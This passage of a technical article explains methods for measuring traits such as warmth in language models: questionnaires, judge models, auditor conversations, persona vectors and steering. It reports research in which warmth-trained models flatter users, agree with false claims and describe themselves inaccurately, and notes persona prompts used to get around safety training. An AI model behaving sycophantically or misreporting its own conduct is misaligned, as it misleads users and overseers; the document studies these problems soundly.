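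When users won't type a tag and the developer doesn't need to turn warmth off, dropping the labels is the simplest choice. Plain SFT on the 950 warm answers loses very little of the information in the labels and can't tie warmth to a tag. The 50 blunt answers are still useful for testing, for example to check whether the trained model assigns them lower probability than warm answers to the same messages.

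## Measuring a trait from what the model says and does

Comparing the probabilities of warm and blunt answers is quick, but users see only the answers a model writes. Researchers use six main methods to measure traits from what a model says and does, ranging from asking it about itself to following it through a long conversation. These methods often give conflicting results, so the choice of test can determine whether label training appears to have worked.

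### Personality questionnaires

A questionnaire item is a statement such as "I value cooperation over competition". The model rates how accurately the statement describes it, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). Some statements are reverse-keyed, meaning agreement indicates less of the trait, so the scorer subtracts their ratings from 6 before averaging.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) made the most thorough case for using such tests on models. Nature Machine Intelligence published the final version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44. To get varied answers from one model, they put short self-descriptions, such as one about working in an animal shelter, before the statements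 and varied the instructions, which produced 1,250 versions of each test.

They checked reliability, which is whether answers about the same trait agree with each other, and three kinds of validity:

- Scores for a trait on one questionnaire should correlate with scores for the same trait on the other.
- They should correlate less with scores for different traits.
- They should relate to other qualities as they do in people, so that agreeable profiles, for example, report less aggression.

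For large chat models, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait were strongly correlated. The average correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.59 for the much smaller Llama 2-Chat 7B and about zero for base models.

The comparisons so far are only between questionnaires, so the researchers also had four models write social media posts under 2,250 persona prompts, each setting one trait to one of nine levels. A separate tool then rated the personality in the posts. Questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. However, the models received the same persona prompts before the questionnaire and before the posts, so the result only shows that a model follows a persona prompt consistently in both tasks. A questionnaire still may not measure the model's default persona.

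### Agreement with any statement

A model may also tend to agree, or disagree, whatever the statement. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated this response bias from the trait. F is a model's average answer to the ordinary statements, R is its average answer to the reverse-keyed ones before any subtraction, and 3 is the middle of the scale:

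trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

Two of the statements about neuroticism are "I worry about things" and, reverse-keyed, "I keep my cool". A model that answers 5 and 1 has a trait score of 5 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with no reverse-keyed statements would make the second model look neurotic.

Bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences in Big Five answers across 56 chat models, compared with 9–16% among 20,993 people. Five models answered every statement with the same number. The ten proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, but most of them still had more than people did.

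Bias can also make a poor test look reliable. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed statements, the models' answers agreed well enough to score 0.85 to 0.96 on the usual reliability measure, which psychologists would normally consider good. On fully balanced tests, agreement fell to about zero.

Label training could change this bias. A model trained on answers that validate the user may become more likely to agree with any statement, and if every statement in a questionnaire is like "I comfort people who are upset", that agreement would raise its warmth score. Half of the statements should therefore describe the opposite, such as "I keep to the facts when someone is upset". Balancing the statements doesn't prevent socially desirable answers, though. A model that describes itself in the most flattering way will agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, just as a warm model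 would.

A study by Sophie Körner and colleagues, described in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026), is consistent with such flattering answers. Seven models, each questioned ten times, and 70 people described themselves in German. The models' profiles were fairly stable, and they presented themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. Ten human raters who read the descriptions also scored the models higher on every trait, especially emotional stability. But the raters saw only these descriptions, so their scores can't show whether the models behave that way.

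### The gap between self-report and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire answers of 12 chat models with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposite opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks covered risk-taking, social bias and honesty.

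Only about 24% of the links between models' self-reported traits and their behaviour on tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% had the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, at 82%. Prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy.

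Human patterns may be the wrong standard here, because a developer could well want an assistant that is agreeable but doesn't give in. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this problem by measuring the same qualities through both self-report and behaviour. Contreras wrote 300 items about typical chatbot habits, such as needless refusals and disclaimers, and gave each one 30 times to 25 models. Then 151 people rated a sample of the models' free-form answers for the same qualities.

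The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise alone does not explain the low average. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while the raters judged it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

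Defenders of questionnaires can reply that a test needs validating for each model and use, and that failures in some models don't rule it out for others. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge), Serapio-García describes the method as a way to check how well a given test predicts real behaviour. The published results fit that position for large chat models under persona prompts, where the behaviour measured was the tone of a short post. Contreras, and Meyer and colleagues, tested models in their default state, where the case for questionnaires is weak.

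A third question is whether label training that changes a model's answers also changes its conduct. The evidence is mixed. Nie and colleagues found that training on value ratings usually moved a model's verdicts in the same direction, but Google DeepMind's early models could list their new traits without reliably showing them.

Test wording is a particular problem after training on trait labels. If thousands of documents call the assistant "warm" and "caring", the model needs little more than recall to agree with "I am a caring assistant". A developer can check for this by using test statements that describe warm conduct without any trait words from the training data.

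### Choices in a scenario

A test can describe a situation and offer several responses instead of asking the model to describe itself. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) built TRAIT, a test of this kind with 8,000 questions on the Big Five and three socially undesirable traits, including psychopathy. In one question on extraversion, a user walks to clear their mind and finds that inviting friends makes the walk less peaceful. Two of the four options suggest company and two suggest solitude. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, averaged over two orderings of those options. A score of 100 means that the model always favours the options that show the trait.

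The table compares TRAIT's Big Five questions with two ordinary questionnaires. The figures are averages for GPT-3.5 and seven small open models.

| Test | Answers that changed with the order of the options | Answers that changed when the question was reworded | Refusals when answering freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 62.0% | 22.9% | 53.9% |
| IPIP-NEO | 62.3% | 24.5% | 49.5% |
| TRAIT | 33.5% | 24.5% | 3.1% |

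Scenarios nearly eliminated refusals and halved the effect of option order, but did not reduce sensitivity to wording. A third of answers still depended on the order, so every question needs to appear with its options in both orders. Newer models may answer more consistently.

Lee and colleagues also wrote five scenarios for each description of a trait. For agreeableness, the Big Five trait closest to warmth, the models chose the same way in all five scenarios only 11.7% of the time. A test with only a few scenarios could therefore give very different results depending on which ones were chosen.

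TRAIT scores do change with training. Ordinary SFT raised one model's agreeableness by 22.9 points, and further training with DPO added only 0.6. According to a classifier, the SFT data contained more agreeable than disagreeable text, while the DPO data were almost evenly balanced. For seven of the eight traits, the model's score moved in the same direction as the imbalance in the SFT data. Nobody had labelled these data for personality, so an unlabelled imbalance may be enough to change a trait.

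Models can behave differently when choosing an option than when writing an answer. Contreras also included some scenario questions, and the models' ranking on them was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same qualities. In OpenAI's tests of alignment documents, models differed on multiple-choice questions, but the difference largely disappeared in chat. A scenario can also measure something other than the intended trait. For example, a model that recommends solitary walks may be giving a tired user good advice rather than showing introversion.

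### Ratings by a judge model

A judge model can score free-form answers. The developer sends the trained model a message, such as one from a user panicking about a presentation, and asks the judge to rate the answer's warmth from 0 ("not at all warm") to 100 ("extremely warm"). The trait score is the average rating over many messages, ideally with several answers to each. *Persona Dosing* also reports trait scores out of 100.

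The judge can sort answers into categories instead. *Personascope*, a test of how deeply models adopt personas, includes a request to step out of character, which ends "Speaking as the language model you actually are: who are you?" GPT-4.1 assigns the reply to a category in a written rubric, and the score is how often the target category comes up over repeated runs. Categories are coarser than a 100-point scale, but a category like "comforts the user before advising" leaves the judge less room for interpretation than a score like "72 out of 100".

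Ratings measure behaviour, so they are closer than self-reports to what a developer wants to know. Their main weakness is that a judge model can rate responses differently from people. In Contreras's study, three judge models agreed moderately well with people, with an average correlation of 0.51, but their ratings of verbosity followed word count far more closely (0.87) than human ratings did (0.44). For responsiveness, a broad quality similar to helpfulness, the models' self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, a difference that was barely statistically significant. If the difference is real, a judge's ratings could appear to confirm a questionnaire's results when people's ratings would not.

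A judge's own character also affects its scores. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) gave identical stories to judges trained to have different characters, and the judges' scores differed. The judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family. Choosing a judge from another company would therefore not remove the effect, because that judge has a character too.

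Beliefs can have a similar effect. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge trained to believe a claim rated a bare assertion of it 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness, higher than a well-made argument against it, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. Training a model on a fictional character's beliefs reproduced the bias. By analogy, a judge trained to be gentle might rate an answer as cold just because it corrects the user.

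Asking about many traits at once can also change the result. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found that a judge model's verdict on a rule could change when the rule was part of a longer list. When the verdicts conflicted, the judge had almost always been more lenient with the longer list. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that an answer about giving a child melatonin broke a rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the same answer against a full set of rules. It is safer to rate warmth in a separate request, and to use the same request for every model in a comparison.

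Pooling several judges reduces the influence of any one of them, but it can't remove a bias they all share. *EigenBench* (2025) has models judge one another's answers against a constitution and gives more weight to judges whose own answers score well. This weighting assumes that models that follow the constitution better are also better at judging whether others follow it.

The greatest risk is using the same judge to label the training data and to test the trained model, as Korbak and colleagues did with their classifier. The test then can't reveal the judge's mistakes.

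### Forced choices between traits

Maiya and colleagues measured models' preferences between traits. In a system prompt, they named two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user message, and a judge identified the trait. The researchers drew the pairs from a list of about 150 traits and collected 25,000 judgments for each model.

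They turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system of competitive chess. On the standard Elo scale, the chance of choosing trait A over trait B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 200 points means the model chooses A about 76% of the time. Because the score covers many traits, it can reveal changes that the developer did not think to look for. The trait rankings of the three models became much more alike after each had trained on the "loving" persona, with their average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

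The method works less well for label-trained models because the prompt contains the trait's name. If a model has learned to be warm only after the word "warm", offering it a choice between "warm" and "formal" could bring out a trait that users would never see. Elo scores are also relative, so the score for "warm" can rise because the model chooses competing traits less often, even if its usual answers are no warmer.

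### Classifiers that guess the persona

A classifier can test whether a persona is recognisable without naming it in the prompt. Maiya and colleagues trained a small language model to identify which of their eleven personas had produced an answer. They then added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 messages that were not in the character training data. Models given their persona only by a system prompt often returned to the ordinary assistant's manner, while the fully trained models were the most likely to stay recognisable.

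The F1 score for each persona combines two proportions. Precision is the share of answers assigned to the persona that really came from it, and recall is the share of its answers that the classifier found:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If the classifier labels 100 answers "loving", 80 of them correctly, and misses another 20 loving answers, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. Random guessing among eleven equally common personas would score about 0.09.

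A high F1 score shows that a persona is distinct, but a few stock phrases could be enough to make it so. The classifier also had to choose one of the eleven personas, with no option for an ordinary answer. A more useful classifier for warmth would learn from warm and neutral answers by several writers, so that it couldn't rely on one writer's habits. Telling traits apart is harder than telling high levels of a trait from low ones. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on TRAIT and tested it on statements from the 300-item IPIP-NEO. It identified the level correctly 92.7% of the time but the trait only 63.7%.

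### Conversations run by an auditor model

Every method described so far can miss a trait that fades after the first reply. In a longer test, an auditor model plays the user and adapts to the tested model's replies. *Story Imprinting* used this method to find harmful advice that appeared only after the user became rude.

To measure warmth, the developer could have the auditor play a student who has to give a presentation tomorrow, rejects the first piece of advice, and later claims that rehearsing always makes nerves worse. A judge would read the whole conversation and separately score the warmth of the first reply, the warmth of the last reply, and whether the model corrected the false claim. The correction score matters because Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmer models made more mistakes.

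An auditor that adapts also makes comparisons harder. A blunt reply may lead the auditor to send an angrier message next, so two models soon face different conversations. Fixed user messages, which *Story Imprinting* also used, prevent this divergence. The two-turn "Tell me more" test of Maiya and colleagues takes less computation and gives every version of a model the same opening. In either case, the ten replies in one conversation are not ten independent results, so the developer should average them before calculating any margin of error.

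### A minimum test for a label-trained trait

To claim that labels made a model warmer by default, a developer needs at least the following:

- The test messages are new, and include topics and kinds of user missing from the training data.
- The prompt contains neither the label nor a synonym for it.
- The test measures free-form answers as well as self-report, with a balanced questionnaire.
- There are two controls: the original model, and a copy trained on the same messages with answers in a neutral tone, since any further training can change a model's manner.
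- The developer repeats each kind of training with several seeds, the random numbers that determine such things as the order of the examples.

Suppose a developer trains five warm copies and five neutral ones, and sends 200 new messages to each copy and to the original model. A judge rates the warmth of each answer from 0 to 100 without seeing which version wrote it. The table gives invented averages over the 200 messages.

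| Version | Average for each training run | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52 | 52 |
| Trained on neutral answers | 58, 62, 55, 60, 60 | 59 |
| Trained on warm answers | 71, 64, 75, 68, 72 | 70 |

The warm copies gained 18 points over the original model, but the neutral copies gained 7 without any warm examples. The better estimate of the warm answers' effect is therefore the difference between the two groups, 70 − 59 = 11 points.

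The confidence interval depends on how much the training runs vary. The variance is 17.5 among the warm runs and 7.0 among the neutral ones, which gives a standard error of:

√(17.5/5 + 7.0/5) = 2.21

With so few runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is about 2.38 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is 11 ± 5.3, or 5.7 to 16.3 points. Zero is well outside this range, so the warm answers very probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain.

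With only one run of each kind, the developer could have found a difference of 2 points (64 and 62) or of 20 (75 and 55). Treating all 1,000 ratings for each kind of run as independent would be a subtler mistake, because this leaves out the differences between training runs. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 20, the interval would then appear to run from 9.2 to 12.8.

The wider interval still applies only to these 200 messages. To account for the choice of messages as well, the developer can use a bootstrap, which involves drawing training runs and messages at random with replacement, recalculating the difference, and repeating this several thousand times. The new interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

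More runs and messages can't correct a judge that rates answers as warmer because they are long or flattering, since the same error affects every rating. People should therefore rate a random sample of the answers, also without knowing which copy produced them. If they see no difference between the warm and neutral copies, the developer should suspect that the judge is wrong before accepting the 11-point difference.

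## Measuring a trait from the model's internal activity

Questionnaires, judges and auditors all measure a model by its text. A developer who has the model's weights can also measure its internal activity as it reads or writes. For each token, every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called its activity or activations. Some personality traits correspond to a direction in this space of numbers, called a persona vector. The further the activity lies along that direction, the more strongly the model tends to show the trait.

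### How to make a persona vector

Anthropic introduced the method in August 2025 and tested it on two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For warmth, it would take four steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of opposing system prompts, such as "Be warm and caring" and "Be cold and detached", along with a set of neutral questions.
2. The model under study answers each question several times with each prompt.
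3. A judge model scores the answers, and the developer keeps the coherent ones that match their prompt.
4. The developer records one layer's activity for each remaining answer, averages it over the answer's tokens, and subtracts the mean for the cold answers from the mean for the warm ones.

According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an article explaining the method, Anthropic used 40 questions and collected ten answers to each question under each prompt. *Persona Matters* (2026) applies the same method to seven traits relevant to education and keeps only answers that scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the intended trait and coherence.

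The formula for the vector is:

v = mean of h(x) over warm answers − mean of h(x) over cold answers

Here h(x) is the layer's activity, averaged over the tokens of answer x. To measure warmth in a new answer, the developer projects its activity onto the vector:

projection = h(x) · v / |v|

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |v| is the length of the vector v. Because a judge chose the answers used to compute v, the measurement isn't fully independent of judges. If the judge mistakes flattery for warmth, the measurement may also count flattery as warmth.

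Anthropic checked its vectors by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector v to the model's internal activity while it writes. When Anthropic added the sycophancy vector, the model began to flatter the user.

### What the subtraction removes

Suppose a layer's activity consists of just two numbers, one that rises with an answer's warmth and one that rises with its length. If warm answers average (8, 10) and cold answers average (2, 10), subtracting the cold average from the warm one gives (6, 0). Length cancels out because it is the same on average in both groups, much as features shared by matched answers largely cancel out in DPO.

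If the warm answers were also longer, averaging (8, 13), the direction would be (6, 3) and would partly measure length. The table shows how each direction would score two new answers.

| Direction | Short warm answer (7, 4) | Long blunt answer (2, 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the warm answers alone: (8, 10) | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| Warm minus cold, equal lengths: (6, 0) | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Warm minus cold, warm answers longer: (6, 3) | 8.0 | 8.0 |

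Without subtraction, the long blunt answer looks warmer than the short warm one. With subtraction but unequal lengths, the vector can't tell them apart.

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, sentence structure, format and task as well as in the intended concept. In an example from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), the positive prompt for formality asks for a professional email about quarterly results and the negative one asks for a text to a friend, so the resulting direction could also represent the difference between emails and texts. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reduces the problem by using 200 pairs of sentences per Big Five trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. Anthropic's recipe asks the same questions with both prompts, which matches the topic but not the length.

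### Opposite or neutral answers as the baseline

The standard method subtracts the model's activity on answers that show the opposite trait. A developer could instead subtract its activity on neutral answers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes a version in which the negative examples lack the concept rather than show its opposite.

Suppose the second number rises with aggression. Warm answers average (8, 0), the model's ordinary answers (5, 0) and hostile answers (2, 8). Subtracting the hostile answers from the warm ones gives (6, −8). On this direction, warm answers score 4.8, ordinary answers 3.0 and hostile answers −5.2, so the vector mostly measures a lack of aggression. Subtracting the ordinary answers from the warm ones instead gives (3, 0), and the three kinds of answer then score 8, 5 and 2. This vector better separates warm answers from ordinary ones, the difference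 that matters in a chat model that is rarely hostile.

However, the difference between opposites is larger (a length of 10, compared with 3), so it should be easier to estimate from a few answers. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the two baselines for personality traits. Competent but blunt answers would probably make better opposites than insults, as with rejected answers in DPO.

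### Predicting the effects of fine-tuning

Anthropic's main vectors were for "evil", sycophancy and hallucination. Anthropic wrote system prompts that encouraged each trait to different degrees and measured the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. The projection of this activity onto the trait's vector predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait.

It then fine-tuned the models on datasets that bring out these traits. One dataset consisted of wrong answers to maths problems, and training on it unexpectedly increased all three traits. Both intended and unintended changes in the models' behaviour correlated strongly with how far their activity had moved along the corresponding vectors.

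A vector can also help predict such a change before any training. The developer runs each training answer through the original model, does the same with the answer that the model itself would give, and projects the difference:

projection difference = mean of [h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)] · v / |v|

Among eight datasets, those with a larger projection difference tended to increase the trait more. Comparing the training data with the model's own answers makes sense because warm answers teach a model little if it would have answered warmly anyway, as with inoculation prompts.

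Anthropic also tested the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the examples with the highest projection differences for a trait showed it more strongly than models trained on random examples, and models trained on those with the lowest usually showed it less. This held even after a judge model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. The remaining examples included some that were not obviously problematic, such as requests for romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination.

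### The Assistant Axis and 240 traits

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe on a much larger scale, to 240 traits in three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. For each trait, they used five pairs of opposing prompts and thousands of answers. They kept a trait only if at least ten matched pairs of answers differed by 50 points or more on a judge's 100-point scale. This rule is lenient because ten pairs is a very small share of the total. Passing it shows that a model can express the trait when prompted, but not that the vector measures the trait accurately.

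The 240 vectors were far from independent. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in two of the models, and seven did so in the third. The main dimension ran from traits such as calm and conscientious to traits such as flippant and bitter. In Qwen and Llama, another dimension ran from warm, approachable traits to specialised, intellectual ones. A warmth vector in those models might therefore partly measure how unscholarly an answer sounds.

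Lu and colleagues also made vectors for 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. A role has no obvious opposite, so they compared each one with the average of all the roles. To find what sets the assistant apart, they subtracted the average role vector from the model's activity when it answered as itself. They call the result the Assistant Axis.

The axis can show when a model is moving away from its usual persona. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability were among those that moved the model furthest, and developers are most likely to want warmth in response to these messages. A vector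 that works on single answers may therefore need separate testing on long, emotional conversations.

The axis also affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues kept activity along the axis from falling below a typical value, two of the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around their safety training, without doing worse on tests of ability.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

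The persona selection model proposes that labelled answers mainly select a persona that a language model already has. If so, persona vectors should exist before post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 checkpoints saved during OLMo-3 7B's pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex who had the trait, then asked how Alex would act in a given situation.

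The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Earlier ones may exist, but the method couldn't find them because the model couldn't yet write coherent enough text. The traits developed at different speeds, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early versions could still steer the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

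A second model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results. The main exception was "evil", for which all but the late vectors had almost no effect on the chat version.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts how strongly these traits appear instead of creating them. In OLMo-3, SFT weakened the effect of steering only for impoliteness, while the effects for evil and sycophancy fell after DPO. They attribute the drop after DPO to its preference signal against harmful content, which would fit the idea that negative examples help suppress a trait. But the two stages used different data and came in a fixed order, so we can't tell from this result what DPO's rejected answers contributed.

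### Checking the labels in a dataset

A developer could use a warmth vector to look for mistakes in the file of 1,000 labelled answers:

1. Make the vector from separate questions and answers, so that it doesn't inherit the file's labelling errors.
2. Run each message and its answer through the original model, without any "warm" tag, since a tag could activate the vector by itself.
3. Project the activity for each answer onto the vector.
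4. Send answers whose projection conflicts with their label back to reviewers.

Suppose reviewers mislabelled 2% of the answers, as in the earlier example, so that 19 of the 68 answers labelled "not warm" are really warm. Suppose also that, whatever their labels, 90% of warm answers have projections above some threshold and 90% of blunt ones have projections below it.

| Label in the file | Answers | Projection conflicts with the label | Of these, really mislabelled |
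|---|---|---|---|
| "Not warm" | 68 | 22 | 17 |
| "Warm" | 932 | 94 | 1 |

Checking 22 of the "not warm" answers would find 17 of the 19 mistakes, while checking 94 of the "warm" ones would find only one, so the developer should start with the rarer label. The real results would be worse if the vector and the reviewers made the same mistakes, such as rating long answers as warm.

The developer can also check the pairs used in DPO by projecting the chosen and rejected answers onto several vectors and looking for differences other than the intended one. If the chosen answers are higher in both warmth and sycophancy, the model may learn both.

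Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, developed a fuller version of this idea. Their method searches for any concepts that separate chosen from rejected answers, then lets the developer decide which ones the model should learn. One way to discourage a concept is to subtract a score for it, such as a projection, from the reward:

new reward = reward − λ · concept score

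where λ sets the strength of the correction. To test several such corrections, they planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the SFT examples and 5% of the DPO pairs. This was enough for Llama 3.1 8B to learn each trait. The corrections substantially reduced the traits, though how well they worked depended on the trait and the method.

A fixed set of vectors can miss problems that nobody thought to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two sets of training data that taught a model the same false facts in different ways. The researchers projected both sets onto eight persona vectors, including evil, callousness and overconfidence. Only sycophancy separated the two sets for every fact, and the researchers found even that difference hard to interpret. For evil and callousness, the difference between the sets reversed on some facts.

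### When a vector detects a trait but barely controls it

A direction in the model's activations can predict a trait without causing it. For example, the direction might encode that the prompt describes an extravert, while later layers use other information to produce the answer.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found a large gap between detection and control. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano, and explain its answers. They then gave the model these explanations as character descriptions, recorded its activity while it answered ordinary questions, and fitted a line for each trait:

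trait score = w · activity + b

The direction w serves the same purpose as a persona vector, but it is fitted to the whole range of scores instead of two opposing groups. The directions clearly separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait, even though those adjectives were not used to fit the directions.

Steering was much less reliable. When the model had to choose five of ten statements to describe itself, steering along the best direction for extraversion shifted its choices from introverted to extraverted statements. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect. It seemed to make little difference to free-form answers, although the researchers inspected these without scoring them.

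This weakness may be partly due to the method, because Frising and Balcells added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, while most studies of persona vectors add it throughout the answer. Even so, a developer can't assume that a direction that detects warmth well will also make a model warmer.

A successful steering test can mislead too, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction may change a model's answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore also tested random and shuffled vectors. A successful test also doesn't show that a vector is the only one for its trait. They made vectors for "evil" in their base model from descriptions, dialogues and stories, and each raised the average score by roughly 10 to 13 points out of 100.

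The vector may also capture other traits or a style. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless", and steering towards nervousness changed carelessness too, though by less. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that the side effects of steering in three models shared a pattern running from elaborate to terse answers. Before using a warmth vector, a developer should therefore check that warm answers still score higher on it than blunt ones of the same length.

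### Differences between models

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, made vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it without steering and steering added at most 10 points. They called it "steerable" if its score started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10 points. Of the general personality and style traits, 16 of 19 were steerable in Qwen, compared with 7 of 18 in gpt-oss. The best layer for steering was most often layer 20 in Qwen and layer 15 in gpt-oss.

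Both models were naturally empathetic, patient and gentle. Warmth is similar to these traits, so adding a warmth vector to a chat model might show little effect because the warmth score has little room to rise. Subtracting the vector and checking whether the answers become colder could be a better test, though Zeng and colleagues did not systematically try subtracting vectors. They also used gpt-oss to judge the answers, including its own.

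*Persona Dosing* gives another comparison. The table shows the highest average trait score that ordinary persona vectors reached while the answers stayed reasonably coherent.

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 4.7 | 3.3 | 21.2 |
| Sycophantic | 63.6 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| Hallucinating | 57.3 | 98.7 | 97.2 |

With results this uneven, a developer needs to test each vector in each model.

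### Asking for a particular amount of a trait

The effect of a steering strength of 1.5 depends on the trait and the model. *Persona Dosing* solves this for its trained controller by measuring the average trait score at several strengths on ten questions. It fits a curve to the results, uses the curve to find the strength for a requested score, and tests that strength on ten new questions.

For sycophancy in Qwen, requests for scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across seven traits, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points, depending on the model. This includes only the requests that were possible according to the curve, which were 22 of 28 in Llama, 20 in Qwen and 14 in Gemma. The errors were also measured on averages over many answers, so a single answer could miss the target by much more.

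The researchers had to measure new curves after training the Qwen controller further. On the new curves, a score of 60 required a strength of 1.22 for evil, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination.

Projections have the same problem of scale. A projection of 7 doesn't mean much until the developer has compared projections with people's ratings of the same answers. The same value may also correspond to a different amount of warmth in another model, or in the same model after more training.

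## Changes in traits that were not labelled

Training a model for one trait can change other traits that no label mentions, an effect called spillover. A model trained on the 950 warm answers might also agree with users more often or express more certainty. A test that measured only warmth would miss these changes.

### Why training for one trait changes others

One cause of these changes is that traits occur together in human text. Ibrahim and colleagues cite conversation research that found people often soften difficult truths, tell white lies and avoid directness to preserve a relationship. A model trained on such text may learn to associate warmth with accommodation.

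The same link between traits can exist in the model's internal activity. If the directions for warmth and sycophancy have a cosine similarity of 0.4, training that moves the activity 10 units along the warmth direction also moves it 4 units along the sycophancy direction.

The training answers are a third cause, because every answer shows many traits. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on answers that three other models had written without any instruction about traits. The copy trained on Qwen3 8B's answers moved towards Qwen's traits, with a correlation of 0.90 between its trait changes and the original differences between Qwen and Llama. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini and no better than chance for the third model. If a language model writes the 950 warm answers, training on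 them may also pass on some of that model's other traits.

### Warmth, accuracy and sycophancy

The most direct evidence on a "warm" label comes from Ibrahim and colleagues. They told a model to make text warmer while preserving the meaning and the facts, then trained five models on the rewrites. The trained models still made more mistakes than the original models, which were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the model and the test.

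| Test | Increase in wrong answers after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote. It was 7.4 points on plain questions, 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London as the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. In one example, a user who felt down asked whether the Earth was flat, adding that they thought it was. The original model corrected the user, while the warm one sympathised and agreed.

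Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks on other explanations:

- Warm models did about as well as the originals on mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
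- The researchers trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates changed by between 3 points more and 13 points fewer.
- A system prompt asking for warmth also reduced accuracy, though less strongly and less consistently than training did.

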